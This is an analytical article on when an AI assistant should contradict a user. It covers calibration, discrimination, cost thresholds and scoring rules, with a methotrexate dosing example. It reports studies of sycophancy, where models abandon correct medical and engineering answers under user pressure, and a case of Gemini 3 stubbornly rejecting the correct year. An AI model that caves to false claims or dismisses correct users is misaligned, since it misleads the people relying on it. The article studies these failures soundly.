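# Calibration and discrimination in deciding when an AI assistant should contradict a user

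## Confidence, correctness and disagreement with a user

An AI assistant often answers questions on which the user already has a view. When they disagree, the assistant can keep its own answer, accept the user's, or say that it is unsure. An override rule picks one of these responses for each disagreement. The natural input to such a rule is a confidence signal, which is any number taken from the model as an estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Whether the signal is fit for this use depends on two properties that people often confuse, calibration and discrimination.

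Doctors prescribe methotrexate in small weekly doses for rheumatoid arthritis and on quite different schedules for some cancers. Suppose a user writes that the dose is 15 mg a day for five days, and the assistant answers that patients take it once a week. If the user has arthritis, the user is dangerously wrong. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* gives a starting dose of 7.5 mg once weekly for that disease, and *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg on five consecutive days instead of weekly and developed an inflamed mouth and a blistering rash. Mistakes with this drug are not rare. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of Danish registers that found 173 errors and nine deaths. But if the user has choriocarcinoma, a cancer that usually arises from placental tissue, the same statement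 is right. The dosing text in MIMS, a drug reference service, gives 15 to 30 mg daily for a five-day course.

So the assistant can err by giving way when it was right, leaving the arthritis patient on a toxic schedule, or by insisting when the user was right, telling the cancer patient that a correct treatment is a mistake.

An assistant contradicts, or overrides, a user when it tells the user that its answer differs and stands by that answer. Neither term covers acting against the user's instructions. If a nurse asks an assistant to fill in a chart and a dose looks wrong, the assistant contradicts the nurse by explaining why, not by quietly changing the figure. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) grades medical answers on a five-point scale. It gives the top mark only to a model that neither capitulates nor becomes rigid, and that respectfully explains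 the clinical basis of the disagreement. A model that holds its position without explaining why the user is wrong scores three.

Researchers have far more data on models giving way to users than on models insisting. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put medical questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and then challenged the correct answers with a false claim. The models switched to the false claim in about 7% of those trials, and the odds of switching were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Newer commercial models also give way. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test on engineering statics, a student insisted that a correct solution was wrong. Proprietary models agreed with the student on 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves. The rate ranged from 1.6% for Google's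 Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An assistant can also keep contradicting a user who is right. In a well-known case from early testing of Gemini 3 in 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model what year it was. Its training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection, and it rejected the date, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025). Karpathy showed it news articles and images, but he said it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). It accepted the date once it could search the web.

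Giving way too readily is usually called sycophancy. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) pairs it with stubbornness, which is keeping one's first answer when the supplied context supports another. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define sycophancy more exactly as giving a user's claim more weight than its evidence warrants. Their standard depends on the evidence available at the time, not on who turns out to be right. If a model yields to a user who offers no argument and the user happens to be correct, the model was only lucky. An override rule must also be judged by outcomes, since a bad dose harms the arthritis patient however reasonable the concession looked. The two standards can conflict in a single conversation, but over thousands of disagreements, a rule that weighs evidence properly should also make fewer mistakes.

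The results of Shapira and colleagues count against simply trying to minimize sycophancy. They gave models questions together with a suggested answer; on half of the questions, the model had first been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it 78% of the time. When the prompt presented the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. On these figures, Opus 5 mostly declined suggestions from either source. Most earlier studies could not have detected this because, as *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out, they mainly counted the correct answers that models abandoned and left out the wrong answers that models corrected. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts both, and distinguishes abandoning a correct answer under pushback that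 contains no new information from correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence.

An assistant that is simply more or less willing to yield in general cannot distinguish the arthritis conversation from the cancer one. To do that, it needs a rule based on something that varies from one disagreement to the next.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence signal from a model is to ask it to follow its answer with a number, such as 80%. This takes almost no extra compute and works on nearly any question, but the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and a small change in the wording of the request can change it.

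A designer can instead ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answers can vary, and ten answers of "once a week" out of ten show more consistency than a split of six to four. Ten answers take about ten times as much compute as one. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can be consistently wrong. Gemini 3, for example, would presumably have named the wrong year every time.

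A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. As the model reads a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. Researchers record those numbers for many questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the mark from the numbers. After the model reads a new question once, the probe can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, even before the model has written anything. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial assistant normally lack.

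Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them. They also point out that users don't see these internal workings. Users have only the text to go by, including any hedges in it.

These sources do not all measure the same thing. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated numbers, agreement among ten samples and probes on five Qwen2.5 models. Their probes learned to predict whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with the other signals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of 15,000 stated numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Ghosh and colleagues also offered the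 models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher. The largest of the five models has only 7 billion parameters, so the mismatch may be less severe in current assistants. Still, anyone who reports that a model "is confident" ought to say which signal they used.

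### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a clear calibration failure, in which forecasts that a model stated with 0.93 confidence came true 70% of the time. A probe on the same model gave estimates much closer to the observed frequencies.

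Discrimination is how reliably a signal gives correct answers higher numbers than incorrect ones, whatever the actual numbers are. Calibration and discrimination both assume that someone can mark each answer right or wrong, which is fairly easy for a dose or a date and much harder for an essay.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give an example of perfect calibration without discrimination. A model is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for separating right answers from wrong ones because it is always the same. Suppose this model has 100 disagreements with users, and is right in 60 of them and the user in the other 40. If it contradicts the user whenever its confidence is above a set threshold, any threshold below 0.6 makes it contradict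 the user all 100 times, 40 of them wrongly. Any threshold of 0.6 or higher makes it give way every time, including the 60 times it is right.

The psychology paper *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the opposite case, a hypothetical person who gets 60% of a general-knowledge quiz right and rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be correct and every error as 80% likely. She is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would separate her correct answers from her errors perfectly. However, somebody has to find that threshold. A designer who took her ratings at face value, and wanted her to speak up whenever she was more likely right than wrong, would set the threshold at 50%, and she would speak up even when her answer was wrong.

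Real signals lie between these extremes, and some are close to the constant one. Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly. After a calibration step, stated confidence had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy than agreement among samples did (0.037 against 0.070). It did so by staying near the overall success rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.50. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution, which measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. A designer who chose between the two on their calibration scores would have picked stated confidence, the worse guide to which users to contradict.

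### Origins of the distinction

The term "resolution" comes from weather forecasting. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without ever helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A system that always forecasts the long-run average has zero resolution, according to *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the idea its usual form in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), where he split a common score for probability forecasts into parts for the uncertainty of the events themselves, reliability (the forecasters' name for calibration) and resolution. The split is now a standard method for checking forecasts, as *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier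 score decomposition* notes.

Resolution differs slightly from discrimination. According to CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian reference, a system has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another, even if its forecasts are wrong. A forecaster who predicted rain on every dry day and no rain on every wet day would therefore have resolution. Most confidence signals are at least higher when an answer is more likely to be correct, and for these, resolution and discrimination go together.

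Zhu and Ebert explain in their notes on forecast verification that, in principle, statistical correction can always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution. If it rained on only half of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the forecaster can say 50% on such days in future. This correction cannot help a forecaster who says 30% every morning, because identical forecasts give no way to tell rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, a designer could rescale the quiz-taker's 90% and 80% to match actual accuracy, but no rescaling would make the constant 0.6 distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

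Psychologists came to the distinction by asking people to judge their own memories. Someone who cannot recall a name may still feel sure of recognising it. Nelson (1984), in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, discussed eight ways to score such feelings and favoured a measure of relative accuracy, which depends only on whether people feel surer about the items they get right than about those they get wrong. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) credits Nelson's endorsement with making this measure the standard index in studies of how people judge their own learning.

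Yona and colleagues write in a footnote that psychologists have argued that resolution is more diagnostic of metacognitive accuracy (how well people judge their own knowledge) than calibration is. This goes a little further than Fleming and Lau, one of the two works the footnote cites. Fleming and Lau call both properties important, and they object to researchers who prefer measures of sensitivity, their usual word for discrimination, simply because those measures are free of bias. They also list "reliability" as a synonym for discrimination, which can confuse readers who know the term from meteorology, where it means calibration.

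People who evaluate language models disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Yona and colleagues want researchers to move away from calibration scores because poor discrimination is not visible in an average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result, and found none in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They consider measures of ranking less useful for deployment. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose errors come with a warning. But providing that warning requires discrimination. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish its errors from its correct answers, as their own example of a constant 0.7 implies. Their case for calibration is stronger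 when somebody must act on the number itself, like the designer who set the quiz-taker's threshold at 50%.

Neither paper is about contradicting users. Users dispute only some answers, so a confidence signal that is reliable across all questions may be unreliable on the disputed ones. Which properties of confidence does a rule for overriding the user need?

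## Working out when contradicting the user pays

Suppose the user keeps their original answer whenever the assistant gives way. If the assistant contradicts the user when the assistant is right and the user is wrong, the user may drop a mistake, and *g* (for gain) is the value of that. If the user is right and the assistant is wrong, the user may drop a correct answer or waste time defending it, and *l* (for loss) is the harm.

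Let *a* be the probability that the assistant is right and the user wrong, and *b* the probability that the user is right and the assistant wrong. Both probabilities take in everything the assistant can observe, including the fact that the user disagrees. On average, contradicting the user gains *a*·*g* and costs *b*·*l*, so it pays when

*a*·*g* > *b*·*l*

If exactly one of the two is right, *b* equals 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes

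*a* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a mistaken contradiction does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, then *g* = 1, *l* = 2 and the threshold is 2/3. At *a* = 0.7, contradicting the user has an expected benefit of 0.7 and an expected harm of 0.6, so it is just worth doing. At *a* = 0.6, the expected benefit is 0.6 and the expected harm is 0.8, so it is not. Ghosh and colleagues offered their models a bet on the same terms.

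*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same formula for a model that must either answer a question or abstain. In its experiments on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, a Llama model answered 54% of the questions with 93% accuracy when the penalty for a wrong answer was half the reward for a right one. When the penalty was four times the reward, which raised the threshold, the model answered only 16%, all correctly. A designer who raises *l* should likewise expect fewer contradictions, with a larger share of them correct.

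### When both answers are wrong

A user says that a treaty dates from 1921, the assistant says 1923, and the right year is 1922. Contradicting this user replaces one wrong answer with another. If *n* is the probability that neither is right and *m* is the harm done by the swap, the condition becomes *a*·*g* > *b*·*l* + *n*·*m*.

For the treaty, *m* is about zero. It would be larger if the user replaced a nearly correct answer with one that was far off. It can also be negative, because the disagreement may lead the user to look up the answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes this outcome in its table of human and AI decisions, as the case in which the person and the AI are both wrong but the final decision is right.

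When *m* is zero, the assistant should contradict the user if *a*/*b* exceeds *l*/*g*, even if *a* is below the threshold. Take *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.3, with *g* = 1 and *l* = 2 as before. Contradicting the user has an expected gain of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.4, so it is worthwhile even though the assistant has only an even chance of being right. The user is wrong with probability 0.8, so the assistant can say fairly firmly that the user's date is mistaken, but it should be much less firm about its own date.

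### Confidence once the user has disagreed

The probability *a* is how often the model is right on questions like this one when the user has given a different answer, so it depends on how good the user is as well as the model. This differs from the model's confidence, say 90%, which describes how often the model is right on all questions like this one, whatever the user thinks.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model is right 90% of the time, and users are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so users are equally likely to be wrong whether the model is right or wrong. Over 1,000 questions, users make 200 mistakes, and the model is right on 180 of those. The model makes 100 mistakes, and users are right on 80 of those. They therefore disagree on 260 questions, and the model is right on 180 of them, or 69%.

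| How often such users are right | Disagreements where the assistant is right (per 1,000 questions) | Disagreements where the user is right | Chance that the assistant is right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 60 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 2/3 and confidence of 90%, the assistant should contradict a user who is right 60% or 80% of the time and defer to one who is right 95% of the time.

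The calculation is simpler in odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The assistant's odds are 9, and the three kinds of user have odds of 1.5, 4 and 19. Contradicting the user is worthwhile when the assistant's odds divided by the user's odds is greater than *l*/*g*, which is 2 here. So an assistant that is 90% confident should contradict anyone who is right less than about 82% of the time. It would need to be more than 97% confident to contradict the user who is right 95% of the time.

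With more than two possible answers, the person and the model can both be wrong in different ways, but under independence the ratio of *a* to *b* stays the same. The number of disagreements is harder to work out because it depends on how often they pick the same wrong answer, as *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes in a similar derivation.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) used this kind of calculation in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* to merge people's image labels with a classifier's probabilities. In one example, a person labelled a picture of a bear as a dog, while the classifier gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. Taking the person's answer into account lowered that to 0.74, so the combination still correctly contradicted the person. On one set of images, the error rate was 4.62% for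 the person, 6.10% for the classifier and 2.85% for the combination. Both of their datasets consist of images, and they warn that the gains may not carry over to answering questions.

Their experiments also show why the confidence has to be calibrated. They took classifiers that gave identical answers and changed only how extreme the probabilities were. When the classifier was underconfident, the combination mostly followed the person. When it was overconfident, the combination mostly followed the classifier. In both cases, the combination made more errors than with calibrated probabilities. In the table above, a model that reports 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time is no more likely than the 80% users to be right when they disagree, so it should defer to them.

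Models that correct other models show the same gap between overall accuracy and accuracy in disagreements. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) let more accurate helper models overrule a base model's majority answer when enough of the helpers' answers agreed. When at least seven of the eight helper answers had to agree, 84% of the overrides corrected a wrong answer, but when all eight had to agree, only 54% did. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, a designer could not have predicted either figure from the helpers' overall accuracy.

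### Correlated errors

The assumption that users and assistants make mistakes independently is an idealization. Many of the same questions are hard for both people and models, and models are trained on text that contains people's mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* describes independence as most plausible on easy questions, where people's mistakes are rare and more or less random, but users and assistants probably disagree less often about those.

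If the assistant and the user tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of their disagreements. With the 80% users, independence predicts that the user also gets 20 of the assistant's 100 mistakes wrong. If the user gets 80 of them wrong instead, the assistant is right in 120 disagreements and the user in only 20, so the chance that the assistant is right rises from 69% to 86%. With the 95% users, who are more accurate than the assistant, that chance falls. If 40 mistakes are shared, the assistant is right in 10 disagreements out of 70, or 14%, instead of 32%.

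Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Suppose the model already makes perfect use of everything in the question, and the user knows nothing more. The user's disagreement then carries no information, so 90% remains 90%, but the independence formula would still cut it to 69%. They tested the formula on images that the person and the classifier could both see, and the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination. It did produce the best combination when they simulated a person who knew only a patient's age, sex and the site of a skin lesion, while the classifier saw only the picture. So the formula is most trustworthy when the user's answer rests on different information from the model's.

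The correlation between people's errors and a model's errors varies greatly by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared numerical forecasts by people with forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the 0.96 to 0.50. Neither task involved users arguing with an assistant, so a designer cannot use these numbers, but they are a reason to measure the correlation instead of assuming it is zero.

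Correlated errors also make it less useful to ask other models for a second opinion before contradicting the user. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they are all wrong on one question in a thousand. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that advisers with similar errors are unanimously wrong more often than independent ones. If the three models always erred together, all three would be wrong on one question in ten.

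### Private facts

The assistant in the methotrexate conversation knows which disease the user has only if the user mentions it. Suppose that of every 100 people who write that the dose is 15 mg a day for five days, 90 have arthritis and ten have choriocarcinoma. If they all use the same words, *a* is 0.9 in every conversation, so the assistant contradicts all 100 and is wrong ten times. Knowing more pharmacology would not prevent those errors.

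Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that hand each case to either a person or a model. A system without access to facts only the person knows can use only the person's average accuracy over those facts, so it makes avoidable errors whenever those facts determine whether the person or the model would be the better judge.

But an assistant can ask what the drug is for. With *g* = 1 and *l* = 2, contradicting everyone is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per conversation, while asking first and contradicting only the arthritis patients is worth 0.9. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the delay and bother reduce the value by less than 0.2. In general, a question that would settle the matter is worth up to *a*·*g* or *b*·*l*, whichever is smaller, so it is most useful when the decision is close.

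*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* uses the term "broken leg" cases for when a person correctly spots an algorithm's error, and calls them relatively uncommon. The term comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who imagined a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but has no data on whether that person has just broken a leg. These cases are likely to be more common among disagreements than among all decisions, since a person who spots an error has a reason to object.

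Private facts can reverse the usual link between confidence and contradiction. An assistant might be 90% confident about standard doses, where people who object usually know of some unusual circumstance, and 70% confident about drug interactions, where people who object are mostly guessing. When users disagree with it, it might be right 40% of the time about doses and 60% of the time about interactions. If *g* and *l* are equal, it should then contradict users about interactions but give way on doses, which no single confidence threshold can achieve.

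In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study people who make decisions with a classifier's help. They prove that such reversals can occur even when the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated, because confidence that is accurate on average over everyone can be wrong among people who hold a particular view with a particular strength. They also show that calibrating within each level of the person's own confidence removes the problem.

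### Users who object for a reason

The table treats users as if they answered every question. Often the assistant answers first, most users say nothing, and a few object. Suppose users object to 5% of the assistant's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the assistant is right on 900 questions out of 1,000, it receives 45 objections to correct answers and 40 to wrong ones. When a user objects, the chance that the assistant is right falls from 90% to 53%. If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, the chance would stay at 90%.

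So the calculation has to use users' accuracy when they choose to object. Their accuracy across all questions could be much lower.

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) calculates the log-odds that a piece of work is correct by taking the log-odds before the user replied and adding a term for what the reply reveals. Bui notes that this term may not be zero, because even a brief complaint with no failing example can signal a real mistake. But a model that judges its work only after reading the complaint may also discount its own earlier checks, which gives the complaint more weight than it should have.

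In one of Bui's examples, two coding agents had written code that passed all 153 tests, and a simulated user told each that the cookie handling didn't seem right and should be redone. One agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. The other had recorded a confidence of 0.95 and the relevant passing test before it saw the complaint. It kept the code and asked which case needed changing, which took little effort and could show whether the user knew something the agent didn't.

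### Choosing the gain and the loss

Bui's cost formula uses the same two quantities under other names. The cost of breaking correct work after a mistaken complaint is what a correct contradiction saves, or *g*. The cost of leaving a real defect in place is *l*. Bui weights them by the share of complaints that are mistaken, which can matter as much as the costs do. Suppose one agent wrongly yields to 10% of mistaken complaints and ignores 30% of valid ones, while another yields to 30% and ignores 10%. Both average a 20% error rate across the two kinds of complaint. If the two costs are equal, the first agent's errors cost less than half as much as the second's when 90% of complaints are mistaken, and more than twice as much when only 10% are.

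Whether anyone can undo a mistake usually matters most. Giving way to the arthritis patient can lead to poisoning, so *g* is very large. A programmer who keeps old versions of a file can restore the working one in a minute, so giving way wrongly does little harm.

*l* depends heavily on whether the user can check what the assistant says. A cancer patient who hears from an assistant that the prescribed dose is wrong may phone the hospital and lose ten minutes, or may skip a treatment. Who bears the harm also matters. When a nurse asks about a patient's dose, the patient bears the consequences of either mistake without having taken part in the conversation, which is an argument for counting the patient's harm in full even if the nurse would rather not be corrected.

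Since the user makes the final decision, a contradiction has an effect only if the user accepts it. Suppose users who are wrong accept a correction 60% of the time, and users who are right accept a mistaken one 20% of the time, because they have good reasons for their answer. The expected gain then falls from 1 to 0.6 and the expected loss from 2 to 0.4, which lowers the threshold for contradicting from 2/3 to 0.4. If users believe whatever the assistant tells them, the threshold returns to 2/3. An assistant can therefore disagree more freely if it shows its evidence and leaves the user room to reject the correction.

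*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, and its penalties are consistent with this. An assistant loses eight points for making an important decision for the user or pushing hard for one option. It loses two points each for not saying that the decision is up to the user and for giving advice that rests on facts it cannot know.

A contradiction takes time to read even when it is correct. Byun and Wilder model a similar choice, in which an investment costs *c* whether or not it succeeds and returns 1 if it does. The investment is worth making only if its chance of success is at least *c*. Adding a fixed penalty of 0.2 for reading time to the override condition raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.73. Correcting a trivial slip, with a gain of only 0.1, would not be worthwhile at any level of confidence, because the penalty exceeds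 the gain.

Lost trust also belongs in *l*, since a user who has caught the assistant in a mistaken contradiction may ignore the next correct one. But lost trust is easy to confuse with annoyance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can keep her own answer or switch to an AI's. If only accuracy counts, she switches whenever the AI is more likely to be right. If others can see that she relied on the AI and penalize her for it, she sometimes keeps the answer less likely to be right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a penalty worth ten percentage points of accuracy, she would keep an answer she was only 75% sure of. Training on user ratings could distort an assistant's choices in a similar way, because people give higher ratings to responses that affirm them, according to work that Shapira and colleagues cite. A designer who estimated *l* from ratings would be counting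 annoyance at a correct contradiction as harm.

### If nobody knows the costs

One objection is that nobody knows *g* and *l*. The same assistant talks to nurses, patients and novelists, and it rarely learns what any of them did next. An estimate such as "twice as bad" can therefore seem made up, yet the whole rule depends on it. Shapira and colleagues have a similar doubt about the probabilities. They treat Bayes' rule as the ideal standard, but in ordinary conversation it is usually impossible to know the model's initial confidence and how informative the user's claim is, both of which the rule requires. They do not propose a universal rule, and say that the right weight depends on the system's intended role and the stakes.

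A rule for when to contradict users implies how bad a mistaken contradiction is compared with a missed one, even if the rule leaves this out. Contradicting users above a threshold *t* is the best policy only if *l*/*g* equals *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.9 only if a mistaken contradiction is nine times as bad as a missed one. Always giving way makes sense only if correcting a user is worth nothing, or if the harm from a mistaken contradiction is practically unlimited.

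*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* demonstrates this with a rule that has no setting for how bad a wrong answer is. On at least 98.4% of prompts in every test, it made the same choice as a rule in which a wrong answer is exactly as bad as a right one is good. *Room to Reconsider* makes the same assumption in working out when a bare "Are you sure?" helps. If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers when challenged and abandons 10% of its right ones, the challenge raises accuracy as long as fewer than 75% of its first answers were right. If losing a right answer were twice as bad as gaining one is good, the limit for the challenge to be worthwhile would be 60%.

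A rough estimate of how bad each kind of mistake is will often be enough. In the table of users above, contradicting the 60% users is worthwhile as long as a mistaken contradiction is less than six times as bad as a missed one, so a designer who can only place the ratio "somewhere between one and five" already has an answer. For the 80% users the limit is 2.25, which falls inside that range, so the designer needs a more precise estimate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through a business case in which a company monitors the replies that a language model drafts to its customers. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior agent review a correct draft costs $0.42, so a review pays whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.8%. Monitoring remained worthwhile across the plausible range of costs, although the best way to combine the monitors depended on the ratio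 of the two costs.

A threshold shows how much worse the designer considers a mistaken contradiction than a missed one only if the confidence signal is calibrated on disagreements. With a calibrated signal, a threshold of 0.93 implies that a mistaken contradiction is about 13 times as bad as a missed one. If the signal is as overconfident on disagreements as the forecasts in the previous section, the ratio applied in practice is little more than two.

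## Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

Suppose a designer has 1,000 disagreement cases with known answers. The assistant was right in 600 and the user in the other 400. As before, a correct contradiction scores 1 and a mistaken one scores −2, so the threshold is 2/3. Contradicting every user would score 600 − 800 = −200, and contradicting nobody would score 0. An assistant that always knew when it was right would score 600.

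The designer can choose among four confidence signals:

- Signal A is 0.6 in every case.
- Signal B is 0.9 in 500 cases, of which the assistant got 450 right, and 0.3 in the other 500, of which it got 150 right.
- Signal C is 0.7 in 500 cases (350 right) and 0.5 in the other 500 (250 right).
- Signal D splits the cases into the same two groups as B, but it is 0.99 in the better group and 0.80 in the worse one.

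With signal A, the assistant never contradicts anyone, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 2/3, and the net gain is 0. With signal B, it contradicts 500 users, 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a net gain of 450 − 100 = 350. With signal C, it also contradicts 500 users, but 150 of them wrongly, so the net gain is only 350 − 300 = 50. With signal D, which is always above the threshold, it contradicts everyone and the net gain is −200, even though D separates the cases exactly as well as B.

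Researchers rarely report such gains, which depend on how harmful mistakes are in a particular use. They usually report the expected calibration error, the AUROC or the Brier score.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the cases into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

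ECE = Σ *w*ₖ · |*c*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Here *w*ₖ is the share of all cases that fall in bin *k*, *c*ₖ is the average confidence in that bin, and *q*ₖ is the share of the bin's cases that the assistant got right. For signal D, the gaps between *c*ₖ and *q*ₖ are 0.09 and 0.50, and each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.295.

Signals A, B and C all have an ECE of zero, so a designer who looked only at ECE could not tell B, which is worth 350, from A, which is worth nothing. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies models' confidence before and after they reason, warns that ECE alone can mislead in this way and reports AUROC alongside it.

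### AUROC

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) defines the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the assistant has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half.

The example has 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With signal B, 450 right answers are in the 0.9 group and 350 wrong ones are in the 0.3 group, so the right answer has the higher confidence in 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs. In another 75,000 pairs, both answers are in the same group, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500) / 240,000, or 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.60 for signal C. For signal A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

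AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so D also scores 0.81. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale but may still put answers in a useful order. However, the designer can't tell from D's AUROC that the assistant will contradict everybody. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same combination of strong discrimination and high ECE in open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families.

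### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

*N* is the number of cases, *p*ᵢ is the confidence in case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. With signal A, the 600 right answers each contribute 0.4² = 0.16 and the 400 wrong ones each contribute 0.6² = 0.36, so the average is 0.24. The scores for B, C and D are 0.15, 0.23 and 0.279. Lower is better, so B comes first, and D comes last despite its good discrimination.

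Both properties affect the Brier score, and Murphy's decomposition separates them. Take all the cases with the same confidence *c*, and let *q* be the share of them that the assistant got right. A right answer contributes (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one contributes *c*², so the average for the group is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Both sides multiply out to *c*² − 2*cq* + *q*. If the group is calibrated, the first term on the right is zero, but the second remains because the group still mixes right and wrong answers.

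Now average over all the groups, weighting each by its share *w* of the cases, and write *q̄* for the overall accuracy. The second part becomes *q̄* − Σ *wq*². The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so Σ *wq*² equals *q̄*² + Σ *w*(*q* − *q̄*)². Putting this in gives

Brier = Σ *w*(*c* − *q*)² − Σ *w*(*q* − *q̄*)² + *q̄*(1 − *q̄*)

The three parts are the reliability term, the resolution and the uncertainty.

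The uncertainty depends only on how often the assistant is right. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every signal. If the assistant were right in 95% of cases, the uncertainty would be 0.0475. A signal that always gave 0.95 would then get a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks far better than B's 0.15, even though the signal would be as useless as A. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore risky.

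The reliability term measures miscalibration. Despite its name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration.

Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels. In signal B, the two groups' accuracies are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall accuracy of 0.6, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. In signal C, they differ from the overall accuracy by only 0.1, so the resolution is 0.01, a ninth as much.

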